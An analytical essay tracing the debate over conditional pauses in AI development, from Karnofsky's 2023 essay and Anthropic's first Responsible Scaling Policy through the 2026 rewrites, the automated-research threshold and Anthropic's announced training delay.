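Karnofsky's remedy for the confusion was candour. Leahy and Gabe had just demanded the same in much harsher terms, arguing that hiding a belief in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the motive. They wanted ARC (then METR's parent organisation) and Open Philanthropy to say publicly that in a sane world all progress towards human-level AI would stop. They called Christiano's silence the most conspicuous, though he published his views on a pause at almost the same time.

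A commenter replied that it isn't dishonest to campaign for a second choice. Somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Karnofsky met this condition by openly stating in his essay that he would prefer a worldwide pause. But besides candour, Leahy and Gabe wanted people to organise against the companies in the AI race, and Karnofsky was helping those companies write their policies.

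### Would later versions be stricter?

Supporters often defended weak commitments by calling them a first version. Campos wanted evidence, from any industry, of a safety framework that had improved substantially within five years. Aviation safety had taken decades to improve, through "crashes after crashes", and he thought anyone counting on accidents to tighten the rules should say so. Karnofsky endorsed the idea of a first version. He wrote that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but that individual companies often, maybe usually, update their policies faster.

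He gave no examples, and he addressed how quickly policies could change when Campos had asked which way they would change. A company that can quickly tighten its policy can loosen it just as quickly, especially if a rival is catching up. An industry standard is slow to change partly because many parties have to agree, which also makes it harder to weaken.

Karnofsky's financial interest matters most for his judgements that the risk of false reassurance was low and that companies would improve their policies. Readers can't check these without trusting him, though they can check much of the essay, including the claim that more people could accept a conditional pause than an immediate one. Both judgements favoured a company in which he had a stake through his wife, and he did not answer Greg_Colbourn's question about that interest in the thread. Hubinger, who shared his optimism, worked at Anthropic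 and had helped to draft its policy. These ties don't show that either man was wrong, but they are a good reason to want evidence for both judgements from people without such ties.

### Could Anthropic's policy force a halt?

The liveliest argument in the essay's comments was over whether the only existing RSP, Anthropic's, contained a real commitment to pause. One commenter, Akash, complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it continue.

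Hubinger replied that Akash clearly hadn't read the policy. He quoted Anthropic's central promise to pause, its ASL-3 requirements for security and expert testing, and its definition of an ASL-3 model. He called complaints like Akash's "exceedingly lazy takes". A commenter on the EA Forum objected to his tone and thought that, of the passages he quoted, only the ASL-3 definition gave a clear, specific condition.

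Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the substance of Akash's argument. He said the rules on releasing models didn't affect when Anthropic would stop training them. The security rules did, but they were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, regardless of what its models could do. He could not see a situation in which Anthropic would want to continue scaling but be unable to. He compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend part of its computing power on alignment research, which he said nobody would call a conditional pause.

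Hubinger conceded that the commitment was "relatively weak" as a pause on scaling, and that Anthropic could always meet the current conditions with enough time and effort. But Anthropic had to finish the security work before it had an ASL-3 model, so it would have to stop if the model came first. He thought a model only just over the ASL-3 line posed little risk in storage, so it made sense to concentrate on security and release. He agreed that a lot depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4, since ASL-3 had no upper limit. Habryka still thought it "only barely denotatively true" that Anthropic had committed to a pause.

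Much of this can be settled by reading version 1.0:

| Question | What Anthropic committed to | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| When must training stop? | When a model reaches ASL-3 before the required security is ready | Whether Anthropic would ever be caught unprepared |
| When can it resume? | When the ASL-3 containment measures are in place | How long that would take |
| What happens beyond ASL-3? | Anthropic must define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Whether the new requirements would be hard enough to stop it |
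| Can Anthropic change the rules? | Yes, if the board approves and the company publishes the change | Whether it would do so to avoid a pause |

Hubinger was therefore right that the policy contained conditions for a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a later analysis from the research organisation GovAI, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the required protections weren't ready. Habryka was right that a well-prepared company would never meet those conditions at ASL-3, but he underrated the chance that a model would improve faster than expected, which could halt training until the security work was finished.

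ASL-4 looked more likely to cause a long halt. Anthropic's guidance for that level included security against determined states, which Christiano expected to be extremely difficult, and a positive case for safety that would require new science. But the guidance was preliminary, and Anthropic had described its whole framework as "one that will evolve over time". Another commenter summed up the policy as a promise to plan ahead a bit and "pause when they think it's a good idea". The commenter noted that Anthropic had chosen not to promise, for example, that an external board would have to approve certain tests before it went further.

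Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would lead to a pause, and suggested a prediction market. Habryka set up a play-money market on whether the commitments would make Anthropic stop scaling for a month or longer. He and Hubinger would judge the outcome together, and if they disagreed, the decision would pass to a list of other people that included Karnofsky and Christiano. At one point the market's probability was 11%. One participant thought even a "yes" might mean little, since Anthropic could stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%.

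Someone also asked Habryka how he would resolve the market if Anthropic replaced the commitments with different ones. He said he would resolve it as "yes" if the new commitments seemed roughly strictly stronger than the old ones. If they changed in other ways, he would resolve it as "no", because the original commitments would not really have mattered.

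## What became of the conditional pause, 2024 to 2026

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky gave the promises in RSPs a broader name, "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or deployment if it needs time to get them ready. Like METR, he suggested an escape clause in case careless companies rushed ahead. His sample wording allowed a company to stop complying if someone who wasn't complying was "close to building more capable models than ours".

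Karnofsky's sample sentence required only that a rival be moving fast. METR's original clause, to which he referred readers for details, was much harder to use because it required a company to exhaust the alternatives and tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic also widened the exception in its policy. Williams and Freund explain that version 1.0 allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency. Starting with version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

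The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows what else changed before Karnofsky's rewrite:

- In October 2024, Anthropic turned its autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing but not automatically to stricter protections. It dropped the sixfold safety margin and doubled the interval between tests to six months.
- In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building a model at the current one.
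- In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It switched on its ASL-3 protections the same month.

Anthropic also made its policy stricter in some ways. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research and began to require a positive case that a model was far from danger. But in March 2025 it dropped a promise that Hubinger had relied on in 2023, when he argued that harder limits would be ready by the time a model reached ASL-3.

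### What version 3.0 removed and added

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it. He joined the staff in January 2025, and by February he was pushing for a rewrite. He led the work on Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, unless it used the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
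| ASL-3 protections | In force | Anthropic will keep them whatever its competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Later safety levels | Protections set out for two levels ahead | Protections set out for one level ahead |
| Safety goals | Built into the required protections | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not binding |
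| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk, including the risk from some models used only inside the company |

The first row matters most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models. Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping this commitment: the evidence of danger was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the requirements for more capable models were very hard for one company to meet. It could have kept the commitment by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

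Two promises to delay survive in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
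- If strong evidence shows that every competitor at this level has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Karnofsky rated both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as fairly low. Although Anthropic has given up most of its obligation to pause, the policy has made clear since version 3.1 that the company may do so whenever it sees fit.

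### What Karnofsky saw inside the company

Karnofsky described the rewrite as a correction of design flaws, and most of his evidence came from his own work at Anthropic.

Karnofsky counted resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, as a partial success. Anthropic had built classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had made this a priority largely because of the RSP. Keeping the classifiers running also required help from teams with other managers and priorities, which was easier to get because Anthropic had declared the goal publicly. He was confident that Anthropic would have achieved less without the RSP, but unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

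The RSP pushed Anthropic to hire and build for security, which Karnofsky thought was good. But it also concentrated effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to copy out model weights. He worried that duller, more general security work had suffered. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop senior engineers with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met without the new limits.

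Karnofsky was most troubled by the next level. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to keep out state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed one, though he didn't think his colleagues had made unreasonable judgements.

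Anthropic's published decisions offer some independent support for this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so the ruling can't have prompted it, but Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to matter. Without a penalty, the company has less reason to play down what a model can do, but the penalty was also why outsiders cared about the result.

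### The grey zone

METR's 2023 escape clause assumed that a company could recognise immediate danger and prove it to a government. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake. There is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which showed only that they might be dangerous. Laboratory studies could reveal more, but by the time they finished, more powerful models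 were available.

Anthropic could be cautious at this stage because ASL-3 protections were affordable and it could keep selling its models. A pause would cost far more. Other companies and governments would also ask for proof of danger, which a company can't supply if it is unsure whether its models are dangerous.

This is a good reason to doubt that others would follow a company that paused, but a weaker reason not to pause. In the ideal pause Karnofsky described in 2023, development would have stayed stopped until researchers could show that the next step was safe, so a model in the grey zone would not have been built.

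### Why he opposed pausing alone

Karnofsky thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat one company's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better if both held back. Given the politics of early 2026, he expected that a company that paused would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, and a company that pauses may soon lose its lead.

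Karnofsky still thought pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, for example to raise the alarm when the evidence was persuasive and politicians were ready to listen. He had written a private document on what those circumstances might be, but had very low confidence that he could turn them into rules. He also didn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

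One commenter objected that "cautious" describes what a company does, so a developer that drops its limits to keep up with a reckless one is no longer the cautious developer whose lead was worth protecting. Karnofsky's best reply is that Anthropic would still publish what it knew about the risks. That helps if somebody acts on the information, but his own account of the politics gave little reason to expect that anyone would.

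### Was a voluntary pause ever the goal?

Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial pause without the force of law had never been a core goal of RSPs. A commenter challenged this by quoting his 2023 essay, including the passage on a broad consensus that "pausing under certain conditions would be good". Karnofsky replied that the passage fitted his current view, because it would have been strange to write about consensus leading to regulation if he had been hoping for a voluntary pause.

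The 2023 essay supports him on this, since in it company policies lead to consensus and then to law. The Carnegie paper, which the commenter also cited, contains an escape clause. But under both that paper and the METR page he helped to word, a company should promise to stop if its protections aren't ready. A voluntary pause was a means to legislation rather than the plan's purpose, because a company that would never stop is a poor model for legislators.

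Another LessWrong user, aysja, objected to Karnofsky calling the rewrite a normal revision of a first draft. Aysja wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections, not remove the if-then structure, and that some had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky answered that he would never have agreed to change only the details of such a new kind of policy. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

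Oliver Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some had also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. Habryka said Karnofsky was an exception, whose comments to him had always been consistent. These conversations were private, but Hubinger's public insistence in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" makes the report easier to believe. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

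In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made later promises by any AI company harder to trust. He still preferred an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release. Habryka shared that preference. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. By then, the play-money market on whether the 2023 security commitments would force a pause had fallen to about 0%.

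Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they considered honesty better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the Risk Reports because no other leading company explained in a structured way why it was going ahead. But Anthropic still set its own goals and graded its own progress, and they feared that competitors would copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also thought that Anthropic's own reasoning, that one company can't act alone, obliged it to campaign harder for regulation that covers every company.

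### Does any law require a pause?

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under certain circumstances. A commenter replied by citing Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable".

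On paper, that is a conditional pause, but the developer decides when it applies, using criteria from its own safety framework, much as it would under an RSP. Karnofsky was right that the Code doesn't prescribe ambitious protections, but he overlooked that it tells companies to stop in some circumstances.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are weaker on this point. Both require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but the developers decide what goes into them. A company can therefore be held to a promise to pause only if it includes that promise in its framework. Anthropic now covers these legal duties in a separate compliance document, so it could rewrite its RSP without changing its legal obligations in California.

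In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that legislators would treat company policies as a floor, but in these two states they mostly made existing practice compulsory. He concluded that it is much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. Hubinger went further and called it extremely unlikely that RSPs would now become the regulation his own 2023 plan depended on.

### Anthropic's threshold and delay in late 2026

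In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Under the plan, which he restated that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, evaluator access, without waiting for its competitors, and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

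Anthropic was meanwhile approaching its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, one way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, or two years of progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined yearly gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubling the rate makes it 81-fold (9 × 9).

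Anthropic said in a prospectus amendment on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that the company had concluded the opposite about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a document dated the day before. Both can be true, because the prospectus was based on expected models and the overall rate of progress, not on any current model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, the outside evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

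Karnofsky says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown once a model crossed the equivalent line. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue its roadmap goals and submit any heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model to outside review. It has to delay only in the two cases described above. Anthropic's announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be candid once doing so no longer triggered a halt, though a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

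On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. That period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

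In February, Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Anthropic has now slowed down on its own, but its executives chose to do so without a rule requiring it. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic is also unlikely to have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

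In his November essay, Amodei still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so stopping would depend on what the company's leaders believe rather than on a test result.
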